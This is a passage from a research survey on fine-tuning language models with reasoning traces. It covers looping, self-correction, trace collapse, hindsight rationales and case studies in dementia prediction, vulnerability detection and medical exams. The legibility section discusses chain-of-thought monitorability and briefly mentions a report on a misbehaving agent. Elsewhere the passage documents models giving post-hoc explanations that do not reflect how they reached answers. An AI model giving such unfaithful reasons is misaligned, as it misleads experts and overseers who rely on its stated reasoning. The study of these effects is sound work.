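Other habits carry over too. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, found that students reuse their teachers' grammatical patterns in tasks such as summarization, though shared phrases did not reliably identify the teacher. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), adding more long traces to a chat model's training data raised its scores on science and maths but also made it reflect and backtrack excessively. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) warns that training on traces cut to a fixed length may teach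 a student to stop partway through its reasoning.

### Repetition and self-correction

Small students also repeat themselves far more than their teachers do. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 tokens (words or word pieces) appeared at least 20 times. When both models always picked the most likely next token, a student with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 30% of its responses to competition maths problems, and its teacher in 4%. In one response the student kept restating how to form a two-letter word. Adding randomness to the choice of tokens removed most of the loops, but the student still wrote longer responses than its teacher.

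Their explanation is that restating a fact is easier to learn than making progress. Suppose a teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time and restates something 30% of the time. A student that cannot tell the right step from four other plausible ones spreads the 70% evenly over all five, giving each 14%. Restating still has 30%, so a student that always takes the most likely option will restate, while the teacher would take the right step.

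A model seldom changes its answer after a phrase such as "let me double-check", though the phrase suggests that it might. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied what eight reasoning models did on maths problems after reaching a first answer. More than 90% of the re-examinations confirmed the previous answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Re-examination took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The final recount in the contract example is typical in that it left the answer unchanged, unlike the turn to clause 21.

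Training on more re-examination does little to improve self-correction either. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on traces that stopped at the first candidate answer or continued to later ones, up to the sixth. Training on traces that stopped at the sixth gave 4.05 points more accuracy than training on those that stopped at the first, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. These results are all from maths, where a model can redo a calculation. A physician's or lawyer's question often can't be checked that way, so there is little reason to expect re-examination to be more productive there.

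### Stock phrases and details of the case

An expert can check an explanation only if it is specific to the case. *EarlyDx* (2026) gives examples of hindsight rationales for emergency diagnoses. The one that reviewers rated correct cites a specific early finding that supports the diagnosis. The partly correct one includes the right diagnosis but relies on the patient's history without explaining the acute illness, and the incorrect one contains a conclusion that the record doesn't support.

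In security, *VulInstruct* (2025) examines 50 cases in which ReVD, a vulnerability detector trained on large amounts of reasoning data, rightly called the code vulnerable but gave faulty reasons. In 26% of them, ReVD offered only vague statements such as "potential memory safety issues". In another 14%, it named the right type of flaw but described an attack that could not realistically reach it. The sample includes only cases with faulty reasoning, so these percentages don't show how often ReVD's explanations are vague overall.

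Fine-tuning can also make reasoning more specific. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) used a model to compare 50 pairs of outputs, and it rated the fine-tuned model's reasoning better grounded than the prompted base model's in 78% of them. The fine-tuned model's outputs were also more detailed, which may have biased the ratings.

A well-organized explanation can still lack specific content, such as the most important inference in a clinical note. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) scored models on clinical writing tasks against criteria set by experts. The models met 87.5% to 100% of the criteria for format and style, but only 28.5% to 44.8% of those for reasoning and safety.

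### Legibility

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures the legibility and coverage of reasoning traces. Legibility is whether a person can follow the trace, and coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning a reader would need to reach the same output. A judge model scored traces from five reasoning models on a scale of 0 to 4 for each measure, using hard questions the models had answered correctly. All five averaged more than 97% of the maximum for legibility and more than 95% for coverage. The judge described traces that lost points for legibility as "repetitive and circular" or convoluted. The scale does not penalize length or wrong turns, so a trace that takes a long time to read can still get full marks.

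Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, used a more practical test, giving small models a growing portion of a trace and recording how often they could finish the problem. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 models on questions in maths, science and law school admissions. The more accurate models tended to write less helpful traces (a correlation of −0.39), and the most accurate model ranked 11th for helpfulness. R1 ranked third, while a model distilled from it ranked tenth, although the two were almost equally accurate (70% and 68%). However, a specialist might easily fill in a step that the small models could not.

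Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does not encourage readable reasoning, as R1-Zero's mixture of languages showed. The leading developers now report on readability, and Davies and Bearman (2026) reviewed their disclosures up to mid-October 2026 in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Google DeepMind describes the traces of its Gemini 4 Argon model as legible and informative. In a report on a misbehaving agent, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside extracts from the agent's reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the original.

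### Reasoning-trace collapse

Fine-tuning can also remove the trace altogether. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, took four open-weight reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on 2,674 chemistry questions. Each training response contained a short explanation and a final answer, but no separate trace. The researchers then sorted the models' outputs into four categories:

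- valid, if the trace was complete, had some content and could be separated from the answer
- empty, if the markers for a trace were there with nothing between them
- missing, if there was no trace to extract
- truncated, if a trace began but never finished

The table gives results on 256 new chemistry questions. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of correct answers and the second is the percentage of outputs with a valid trace.

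| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | With loss masking | With teacher traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29 / 73 | 54 / 0 | 45 / 83 | 51 / 99 |
| Llama-R1-8B | 32 / 57 | 55 / 0 | 39 / 54 | 55 / 98 |
| Nemotron-7B | 34 / 73 | 54 / 0 | 50 / 82 | 45 / 98 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24 / 84 | 20 / 59 | 32 / 71 | 11 / 24 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen, Llama and Nemotron answered far more questions correctly, but all of Qwen's traces were empty and almost all of Llama's and Nemotron's were missing. A developer who measured only accuracy would have called these three models a success. Olmo mostly failed by leaving traces unfinished.

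The damage sometimes spread to other subjects. On school maths problems, the share of Qwen's responses with a valid trace fell from 98% to 60%, and its accuracy fell from 95% to 80%. Fine-tuning mainly reduced how often Qwen wrote out its reasoning. When it did write a valid trace, its answer was still right 98% of the time, and a model judge rated 92% of a sample of these traces correct, compared with 94% before fine-tuning.

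This happens because, in Qwen's default format, a training example without a trace contains an empty one, so the loss falls as the model learns to close the trace as soon as it has opened it. Loss masking gives the tokens of the empty trace a weight of 0, so the model still learns the answer, but skipping the reasoning no longer lowers the loss. The version in the table masks the question as well. Leaving out the trace markers is not a reliable fix. It helped Qwen on the maths problems, but Llama kept 71% of its chemistry traces when the examples included an empty trace and almost none when they didn't.

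Masking preserved many of the traces, but three of the models gave fewer correct answers than after ordinary fine-tuning. Teacher traces did better for Qwen and Llama and much worse for Olmo. The teacher, GPT-5-mini, saw the correct answer and wrote a concise summary of the steps leading to it, starting with "Okay," as the prompt required. The 98% or 99% of traces classed as "valid" may therefore be short hindsight rationales in a new style, since the categories record only whether a trace is present and complete.

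The larger Qwen3-14B showed the same collapse, as did Qwen3-8B when the researchers fine-tuned it on maths or code. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports a similar effect. Fine-tuning a model directly on decisions about whether to intervene improved the decisions it made without reasoning, but suppressed its reasoning. A masked version kept the reasoning in about 99% of cases, but decided no better than the original model did when it reasoned.

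For a specialist firm, the risk comes from the training data that is easiest to get. A law firm might have 3,000 old clauses marked "flag" or "accept" with no record of anyone's reasons. Qwen's valid chemistry traces had fallen to about 10% after 1,600 training examples, so a file of that size could be enough to cause a similar loss. The firm's data would also lack the explanations that the chemistry set included in its responses for the model to imitate. To notice the loss, the firm would have to count both valid traces and correct flags on its own clauses before and after training. Otherwise it may find out only when a lawyer asks why the model flagged a clause and gets an explanation that the model wrote after making the decision.

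## Controlled experiments on training with and without traces

To find out what traces contribute, researchers train the same model on the same questions and answers, with and without traces, and compare the results. Some also train it on false or meaningless traces. If the model then answers as well as it does after training on correct traces, its accuracy isn't evidence that its reasons are sound.

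### Correct and incorrect traces

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, used traces that a program could check. Each question came with a text containing the answer, and each trace named the type of question and quoted the fact needed to answer it. For example, one text lists ten facts about Morus Hasratyan, and the question is who else employed Hasratyan while Hasratyan worked at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. The correct trace names the relation "during" and quotes the fact that Hasratyan worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. To make the incorrect trace, the researchers used a wrong relation and a wrong fact but kept the correct answer.

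That question comes from CoTemp, a set of questions about overlapping dates. The researchers also used MARCO, which pairs real search queries with long web passages, and bAbI, which tests skills such as counting and deduction. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after supervised fine-tuning.

| Questions and model | No traces | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
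| CoTemp, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

No kind of training consistently gives the best scores. Training on correct traces beat training on incorrect ones in four of the seven rows, but it beat training without traces in only two, once by just 0.3 points. On CoTemp, both small models did best after training on incorrect traces, while the 8-billion-parameter model did worst after the same training. The biggest gain from correct traces was Qwen's on MARCO, from 3.4% to 26.3%, but incorrect traces raised its score to 20.3%, so most of that gain did not depend on the traces being correct. Some differences are tiny, such as the three questions out of 376 that separate Qwen's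 two bAbI scores with traces. The researchers also give only one score per setting, so readers can't tell how much the results would vary between training runs.

Their explanation is that the students learn the layout of a trace followed by a correct answer but ignore the trace's content. After training on incorrect traces, the small Llama model labeled the relation in the Hasratyan question "overlap" and cited a job at the Royal Air Force College Cranwell in 1959, but still gave the correct answer, "History Museum of Armenia". A lawyer would face a similar problem if a model flagged the right clause but quoted a different one as its reason.

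Training on correct traces also left many outputs in which only the trace or only the answer was correct. Qwen quoted the right fact for 79% of the CoTemp questions but answered only 53% correctly, so on at least 26% it quoted the right fact and answered wrongly. On bAbI, by contrast, about 72% of outputs combined a faulty trace with a correct answer, and only 23% got both right.

Bhambri and colleagues go further and argue that the correctness of the trace is independent of the correctness of the answer. They ran a chi-square test on the two small models after training on incorrect traces. The values were 0.34 and 2.93, both below the 3.84 needed for significance, and they concluded that "the null hypothesis is correct".

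A non-significant result doesn't prove that a trace's soundness and the answer's correctness are independent. Suppose a model writes 10 sound traces and 90 unsound ones, and answers correctly after 8 of the 10 (80%) and 54 of the 90 (60%). Despite the 20-point gap, the chi-square value is only about 1.5, because ten sound traces are too few to rule out chance. Models trained on incorrect traces also write few correct ones, so this test could easily miss a real connection.

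### How readers rated the traces

The researchers also fine-tuned four models on CoTemp with traces from DeepSeek's R1, with GPT-4o-mini's summaries or explanations of those traces, or with the rule-built correct traces. R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, and the rule-built traces did worse than the summaries and explanations.

They then recruited 100 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Most had a university degree, but the researchers did not select them for expertise. Each participant saw five questions, each with a model's answer and a trace, and rated the trace from 1 to 5. Each group of 25 people saw one kind of trace.

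| Rating | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Rule-built traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand the model's conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Effort (lower is better) | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |

R1's traces were the best training material for most of the models but got the worst ratings on every question. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* reports that the differences in ratings between R1's traces and the rule-built ones were statistically significant. The rule-built traces are only two sentences long, which probably helped their ratings.

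It isn't clear whether the participants read the training traces or the students' output. The main text describes the four kinds of training trace, but the example tables in the appendix are headed "Trace generated by model after SFT" (supervised fine-tuning), which would make them the students' output. The labels inside the tables, such as "DeepSeek R1" and "LLM-generated R1 Summary", fit the training traces better. If the participants read training traces, they rated only the teachers' writing, not the students'.

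The ratings also don't measure accuracy, because participants rated the texts without having to decide whether the model was right. One question asks which position Pierre-Joseph-Olivier Chauveau held while he was a member of Canada's House of Commons. He was both Speaker of the Senate and Premier of Quebec during that time, according to the dates in the text, and the rule-built trace quotes both facts. The explanation rejects the Senate post on the grounds that nobody can sit in both chambers. That sounds sensible, but the expected answer includes both posts.

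### Predicting dementia

Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, found a more consistent effect on a medical task. Their models predicted from a person's health history whether that person would be diagnosed with dementia within five years. The histories came from a British health database and were sparse, averaging about 18 entries. GPT-5.4 received each training record with the correct outcome and wrote reasons for that outcome, either as one paragraph or in three steps. The researchers fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to output either the label alone or the reasons followed by the label.

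They scored the models by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who later developed dementia than to a randomly chosen person who didn't. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

Training on labels alone gave an average of 0.734, compared with 0.604 for paragraphs and 0.592 for three-step reasons. Even the best result with reasons first, 0.698, was below the median for labels alone, 0.755. These figures cover 504 configurations, which are not independent because the researchers ran each of 72 trained models with seven ways of choosing output tokens, always on the same 853 test records.

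Increasing the training set from about 1,500 to 15,300 records did not close the gap. It raised the average by 0.065 for labels alone, by 0.030 for paragraphs and by almost nothing for three-step reasons. Using a base model built for reasoning did not help either. Qwen3-8B did better than Qwen2.5-7B when trained on labels alone, but worse when it had to write reasons first.

Poor medical content doesn't seem to be the cause. A clinical expert rated a sample of GPT-5.4's reasons on logic, biomedical correctness, relevance to dementia and fidelity to the record. The average scores ranged from 7.0 to 8.7, apparently out of 10. But only one expert rated them, and the paper doesn't give the sample size. The expert rated the training texts, not the reasons that the fine-tuned models wrote for new patients.

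Su and colleagues also put five worked examples with reasons into the prompts of models they had not fine-tuned. The average ROC-AUC rose from 0.563 to 0.648, which they take as evidence that the reasons contain useful information. They did not test the same examples without the reasons, so the patient histories and outcomes in the examples may account for some or all of the gain.

The damage was much smaller when measured by average F1, which counts yes-or-no predictions instead of comparing risk scores. Average F1 was 0.332 for labels alone and 0.284 and 0.291 with reasons first. The gap may be larger for risk scores because the researchers took them when the model wrote its label. A model that has just argued for one outcome may give nearly everyone an extreme score, which makes it hard to rank patients.

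In a smaller test on heart disease and stroke, the model trained on labels alone had a better ROC-AUC than the model that wrote reasons first, 0.669 against 0.632. At the models' default cutoff, however, the label-only model found about 5 of the 171 people who became ill, while the other model found about 21. A hospital could lower the cutoff to catch more cases, so the label-only model's better ranking may still be more valuable, but a physician who saw only the yes-or-no output would miss more patients with that model.

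### The hindsight mismatch

GPT-5.4 wrote hindsight rationales, knowing each patient's outcome, but the students had to write reasons for new patients without knowing the outcome. This difference is called the hindsight mismatch.

Suppose the factor appears in the records of 80% of people who will develop dementia and 70% of those who won't. If 200 out of 1,000 people will develop dementia, 160 of them will have the factor, as will 560 of the other 800. Someone with the factor therefore has a risk of 160 / 720, or about 22%, barely above the overall risk of 20%.

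The teacher then generates explanations of the outcomes. For one of the 160 cases, it cites the factor as a plausible step toward dementia. For one of the 560 others, it describes the factor as common and not specific to dementia. Both explanations are medically reasonable, and an expert could rate both highly. But each is slanted toward the known outcome, so during training the student can predict the label from the explanation without learning much about which records lead to dementia.

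For a new patient, the student model must write either the alarming version or the reassuring one, and its label will tend to match the version it writes. If it wrote the alarming version for every patient with the factor, it would flag 720 people to find 160 cases.

The errors in the experiment fit this account. The best model trained on paragraphs raised 86 false alarms, compared with 26 for the best model trained on labels alone. The paragraph-trained model often treated smoking, high body weight or abnormal blood fats as sufficient evidence. It also missed some people with several moderate risk factors because their records contained no explicit dementia code.

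Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how much a visible answer steers the writing of a trace. For a question x, an answer y and the tokens r₁, r₂, … of the trace, their measure is the average over all tokens of

H(rₜ | x, earlier tokens) − H(rₜ | x, y, earlier tokens)

H is entropy, the writer's uncertainty about the next token. If a writer describing a risk factor is equally likely to continue with "raises" or "barely", its entropy is 1 bit. If seeing the answer makes "raises" certain, the entropy drops to 0, so the answer has contributed 1 bit to the choice of that word.

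The medical project told its teacher to present leads as its own discoveries. Peng and colleagues found that telling a teacher to hide the answer in this way reduced the number of words the trace shared with the answer but made the writing depend more on the answer, perhaps because avoiding something requires keeping track of it. It worked better to have the teacher first outline the steps abstractly, such as "calculate the ratio" without the number, and then fill in the outline. Students trained on these traces scored up to 10 points higher than students trained on traces with the answer hidden. The training questions came from a general chatbot site, so the method still needs testing on professional work.

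### Answer first, and what it costs

If the written reasons lead the model to worse predictions, it can predict first and write the reasons afterward. Su and colleagues tried this order with the same paragraphs. The table shows ROC-AUC.

| Training output | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Reasons, then label | 0.738 | 0.676 |
| Label, then reasons | 0.814 | 0.788 |

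When the label came before the reasons, both models did at least as well as with labels alone, so the harm came from making the label depend on the reasons, not from training on them. This fits the hindsight account, but it would also fit a simpler one, in which a small model makes errors in any reasons it writes and then carries them into its label. To tell the two apart, the researchers would have to train on reasons written by a teacher that had not seen the outcome.

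When a model gives its answer before its explanation, the explanation cannot have produced the prediction. A physician who reads "high risk" followed by a paragraph about a stroke at 73 can check that the stroke is in the record, but can't correct the prediction by correcting a step in the paragraph. Worse, the explanation in every training example supports the label before it, so the model learns to justify whatever label it gives, even when it labels a healthy patient "high risk".

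Putting the answer before the justification also has a practical advantage for developers. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes prompting a model to answer immediately and then justify its answer. The developer can stop the output after the answer and generate the justification only when someone wants to read it.

### Explanations made of random words

In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) found that training on explanations improved a different kind of judgment. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rate conversations for naturalness, completeness and staying on topic, using scores and explanations from three models of similar or larger size. Adding the explanations lowered the error for all three qualities in all six datasets. Most of the benefit came from the first 25 to 50 words of the explanations, which usually stated the overall verdict.

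The researchers then replaced the explanations with random words. The table shows the squared error in predicted naturalness scores, averaged over seven test sets.

| Text added to the training scores | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0179 |
| Random dictionary words | 0.0168 |
| Random words from all the explanations | 0.0154 |
| Random words from explanations with the same score | 0.0150 |
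| Real explanations | 0.0124 |

Training on words drawn at random from explanations with the same score produced about half of the improvement, even though the words formed no argument. The words still carried some information about the score, since a word such as "robotic" appears more often with low scores. Dictionary words with no such link helped much less. The researchers suggest that the extra text works partly like noise that stops the model from memorizing its training examples. Models trained without explanations often started getting worse on new conversations after one pass through the data.

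Real explanations still did best, so their content or sentence structure matters. But a developer who sees accuracy rise after adding explanations cannot conclude that the model has learned to reason from them. Shah and colleagues don't state whether the model gave its score before or after the explanation. The dementia results suggest this order could be decisive. Most of their test scores came from the same teachers as the training scores, so a lower error mainly means closer agreement with those teachers. On one test set with human scores, the error fell from 0.0175 to 0.0117 when the training data mixed all six datasets.

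### Explanations as a detector's input

A model can also read explanations instead of writing them. *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents VulnLens, a system that looks for vulnerabilities in C and C++ functions. GPT-5.4 describes each function from seven angles, including data flow, memory access and the order in which the code runs. It is not given the correct label and is told not to give a verdict. A separate detector then uses the code and the seven descriptions to predict whether the function is vulnerable.

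This design avoids the hindsight mismatch because GPT-5.4 writes the descriptions the same way for training functions and new ones. In one example, a function reads an item from a list without checking that the position is within the list. GPT-5.4 classified this function as safe when the researchers asked for a verdict on the code alone. But it mentioned the missing check when it described the function's memory access for VulnLens, and the detector correctly flagged the function.

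The researchers trained the detector on 1,000 functions and tested it on 526, about half of them vulnerable. They also trained one version without descriptions and another with the descriptions shuffled, so that each training function had a different function's description.

| Detector | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Code with matching descriptions | 75.5 | 77.2 |
| Code only | 67.9 | 69.9 |
| Code with shuffled descriptions in training | 62.0 | 66.8 |
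| Trained with descriptions, tested without | 71.3 | 67.1 |

Matching the text to the case clearly matters here, because training on shuffled descriptions was worse than using none. The comparison with code only is the fairest measure of the benefit, since a detector that loses its descriptions may do badly just because it was never trained without them.

The detector performed almost as well with much less accurate descriptions. Two reviewers checked 210 descriptions by GPT-5.4 and rated 97.6% and 99.5% of them fully correct. For a smaller DeepSeek model, they rated only 58% and 66% fully correct. The detector's F1 was 77.2 with GPT-5.4's descriptions and 76.4 with DeepSeek's. Trad and colleagues suggest that the detector can find the same evidence in several descriptions and learn to ignore unsupported details. A human reader may not be able to do that, so good detection doesn't show that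 the descriptions are safe to give to an auditor.

The descriptions also help the trained detector but not GPT-5.4 itself. GPT-5.4's F1 was 59.2 when it judged the functions directly and 53.8 when the prompt included its own descriptions. With the descriptions, it called code vulnerable even less often.

An auditor who uses VulnLens gets seven mostly accurate descriptions and a verdict, but no explanation of how the detector got from the descriptions to the verdict. The descriptions were available before the verdict and can influence it, but the auditor can't tell whether a particular flag came from the missing check or from something else in the code. The detector also flagged 31.5% of the safe functions, and each of those false alarms comes with seven careful descriptions too.

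### When traces help and when they hurt

The effect of training on reasons depends heavily on the type of task. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, fine-tuned an older 7-billion-parameter model on 18 tasks, with and without reasons before the answer. Including reasons raised accuracy by more than 40% on all four sets of maths problems and helped on two sets of science questions, but it lowered accuracy on 11 tasks. Many of the tasks outside maths and science were judgments about language, such as whether a review is positive or whether two questions mean the same thing. By two of the three measures of difficulty the researchers tried, harder tasks gained more.

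Hindsight cannot explain those losses, because the teacher worked out its own answers and the researchers kept the traces that reached the correct ones. Rationales written with the correct answer already given don't always hurt either. STaR used them for questions its model had answered incorrectly and still beat training on answers alone.

Training on traces can also help experts by bringing a model's confidence closer to its accuracy. Zhu and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed as the model's confidence. On one set of maths problems, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 61 percentage points after training on answers alone and 6 after training with traces. A physician or lawyer could use a confidence score that tracks accuracy to decide which answers to check. But the gap tended to shrink on the same tasks where accuracy improved,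 so this benefit is smallest where traces reduce accuracy the most.

The effect of training on reasoning traces depends on the training method as well as the task. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) compares methods for detecting harmful combinations of images and text. On three of four datasets, supervised fine-tuning on reasons and labels scored lower than fine-tuning on labels alone, with an F1 of 38.3 against 74.2 on one of them. Reinforcement learning that rewarded both the answer and the reasoning reached 77.0 on that dataset and beat label-only fine-tuning on all four.

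*Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) similarly found that only one method of training with rationales consistently beat training on labels alone, and stressed that training must keep a strong focus on the label.

In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one teacher model answer the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off. The reasoning traces were 5 to 20 times as long as ordinary answers, so the computing power spent on them could have trained a larger model without traces. Traces were worth the extra computing power only for open-ended tasks and for student models with at least 7 billion parameters. Using traces for 25% to 50% of the training data gave most of the benefit.

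These results suggest that traces help when a problem needs intermediate results that the model can't reach in one step, such as counting the days between a notice and a deadline. They are more likely to hurt when the answer depends on weighing many weak signals, as in predicting dementia, because a short explanation mentions only a few of them. This pattern comes from comparing separate studies, none of which varied only the kind of reasoning the task required. Shah and colleagues' conversation ratings don't fit it well, because explanations helped there even though rating naturalness also means weighing many signals.

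A model trained on labels alone may be more accurate, but it may not give physicians or lawyers useful reasons for its predictions. In *TLRD* (2026), models fine-tuned only on labels often ignored requests to explain their predictions or gave shallow reasons. When the researchers asked one of them, Gemma 3-12B, to explain its predictions on a set of dating profiles, its F1 fell to 49.0, below its score before any fine-tuning. A second model could write the explanations, but the experts would then be reading reasons from a model that had not made the prediction.

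## Checking whether the stated reasons are right and drive the answer

A correct answer can come with a wrong explanation, so researchers also check the reasons. To test whether the reasons are accurate, they compare them with a documented software flaw, a court judgment or medical facts. To test whether the reasons drive the answer, they intervene, for example by changing the reasons and seeing whether the answer changes. Neither test depends on whether readers like the explanation.

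### Right verdict, wrong cause

Sun and Meng (2026), in *DREA*, counted how often models flag vulnerable code for the wrong reason, which they call a "lucky hit". They collected 100 Python functions with publicly documented vulnerabilities and paired each one with its fixed version. They prompted three models, without fine-tuning, to judge every function. In one setup, the model saw only the function. In the other, called DREA, it could also use a smaller model to search the rest of the project's code.

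For each vulnerable function that a model flagged, GPT-4.1 compared the model's explanation with the public description of the flaw and the code change that fixed it. It considered the type of flaw, the code involved, the root cause and the method of attack. An explanation that described a different flaw counted as wrong, even if it was plausible. Two security researchers checked 50 of these judgments. One agreed with 96% of them and the other with 94%.

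| Model | Setup | Vulnerable functions flagged (of 100) | Flagged for the right reason | Fixed functions flagged (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Function only | 39 | 23 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DREA | 80 | 36 | 45 |
| GLM-4.7 | Function only | 54 | 29 | 43 |
| GLM-4.7 | DREA | 59 | 32 | 38 |
| GPT-5.2 | Function only | 42 | 31 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | DREA | 53 | 36 | 28 |

Access to the whole project doubled the number of vulnerable functions that DeepSeek flagged to 80, but its explanation was wrong for 44 of them. It also flagged 45 fixed functions, so an auditor reading all 125 flags would find the right explanation in only 36 (29%). For GPT-5.2, the figure was 36 of 81 (44%). Some flags on fixed functions may point to real flaws that nobody has documented, which would make these percentages slightly too low.

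When the models gave the wrong reason, it was often "insufficient input validation", whatever the flaw was. One function in the set publishes a draft. It checks whether the user may publish in general, but not whether they may publish that particular draft. If an auditor believed an explanation about input validation and added validation code, users could still publish other people's drafts.

### Telling vulnerable code from its patch

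Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, tested whether training on reasons helps a model find the real cause of a vulnerability. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on C and C++ functions, either with verdicts alone or with reasons and verdicts. GPT-5.4 wrote the reasons in hindsight, after seeing the correct label, the type of flaw and the programmer's note on the change. The safe functions in the training data were either patched versions of the vulnerable ones or unrelated code.

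The hardest test required telling vulnerable functions from their patched versions, which may differ by a single condition. The table shows the percentage of each that Llama-3.1-8B flagged as vulnerable. For a model that flagged functions at random, the difference between the two percentages would be about 0.

| Safe functions in training | Trained on reasons? | Vulnerable flagged | Patched flagged | Difference |
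|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated code | No | 96.98 | 94.38 | 2.60 |
| Unrelated code | Yes | 69.41 | 64.60 | 4.81 |
| Patched versions | No | 77.65 | 67.62 | 10.03 |
| Patched versions | Yes | 59.84 | 53.95 | 5.89 |

After training on unrelated code without reasons, Llama flagged almost everything. Adding reasons lowered its false alarm rate by 30 points, but also lowered its rate of correct flags by 28 points. When the training data included the patches, Llama and three of the other four models distinguished the two versions better without reasons. Training on reasons mostly made the models flag less code.

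Training with reasons also made the models less sensitive to superficial changes. When Huang and colleagues renamed functions, added comments or inserted code that never runs, F1 fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points for models trained without reasons, and mostly by no more than about 1.1 points for models trained with them. Models trained without reasons also did slightly better when a patch changed more of the code. This link disappeared in models trained with reasons, but Huang and colleagues caution that these models scored so low throughout that a link would be hard to detect.

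The researchers then had another model sort the faulty reasoning into eight types by comparing it with GPT-5.4's reasons. False alarms and missed flaws had different causes. In one setting, Qwen2.5-Coder misread the order in which code runs in 32.0% of its false alarms and misunderstood a library function in 17.7%. For missed flaws, the figures were 6.1% and 5.2%. Misses came more often from confusing categories of flaw or misjudging concurrent code. Other types included arithmetic mistakes, ignoring the surrounding program and inventing code that wasn't there. An auditor who suspects a false alarm could start by checking the execution order and the library functions. But the researchers sorted only the reasons behind wrong verdicts, so their results don't show how often the fine-tuned models flagged a real flaw for the wrong reasons.

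### Medical steps before and after training

In medicine, training on traces has improved a model's answers while making its reasons less accurate. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 20,000 traces that a DeepSeek model had written for medical exam questions. They sampled 64 answers to each test question and used the most common one as the model's answer. Training raised the share of correct answers from 74.7% to 84.1%. It also made the model's confidence match its accuracy better.

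A judge model then checked the steps for factual errors. It saw the question, the correct answer and one step at a time, so it could not be swayed by a trace that was persuasive as a whole. The share of steps with an error rose from 30.6% to 50.3%. The average trace shrank from 8.8 steps to 7.0, but the number of faulty steps per trace still rose from roughly 2.7 to 3.5. Two clinical experts, who did not know which model had written each step, labeled 450 steps and found a smaller increase.

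| Who judged the steps | Before training | After training | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| Expert 1 | 22.8% | 35.8% | 4.4% |
| Expert 2 | 23.7% | 36.6% | 8.3% |

In one example, the model chose the correct option both before and after training, but the trained model confused a kidney's ability to dilute urine with its ability to concentrate it while discussing another option. Across the questions that both versions answered correctly, the share of reasoning steps containing an error rose from 22.1% before training to 37.5% after, so a physician can't assume that a correct diagnosis is supported by sound reasons.

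The teacher had seen the correct answer when it wrote 4.3% of the training traces. Removing those traces reduced the rise in errors by about a quarter, so seeing the answer was only part of the cause. Jiang, Peng and colleagues suggest that the student learned to write like an expert without learning the facts behind each statement, and that the multiple-choice answers did little to correct this. Errors rose less in larger models, from 22.8% to 30.6% in one with 32 billion parameters. Training on the teacher's traces improved the steps in Mistral-7B, which started with much less accurate answers and steps.

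A correct answer is better evidence of valid steps in maths than in multiple-choice questions. A wrong sum usually makes the final number wrong, whereas a model can say something false about option C and still correctly choose option D. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), which used computer-checkable school maths problems, nearly every correct answer came with a valid trace, as long as the problems resembled the training data. The traces could still contain irrelevant steps. When all the training traces included unnecessary quantities, only 40% of the model's traces on one set of problems were free of them, compared with 99.9% after ordinary training.

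### Issues that a legal argument leaves out

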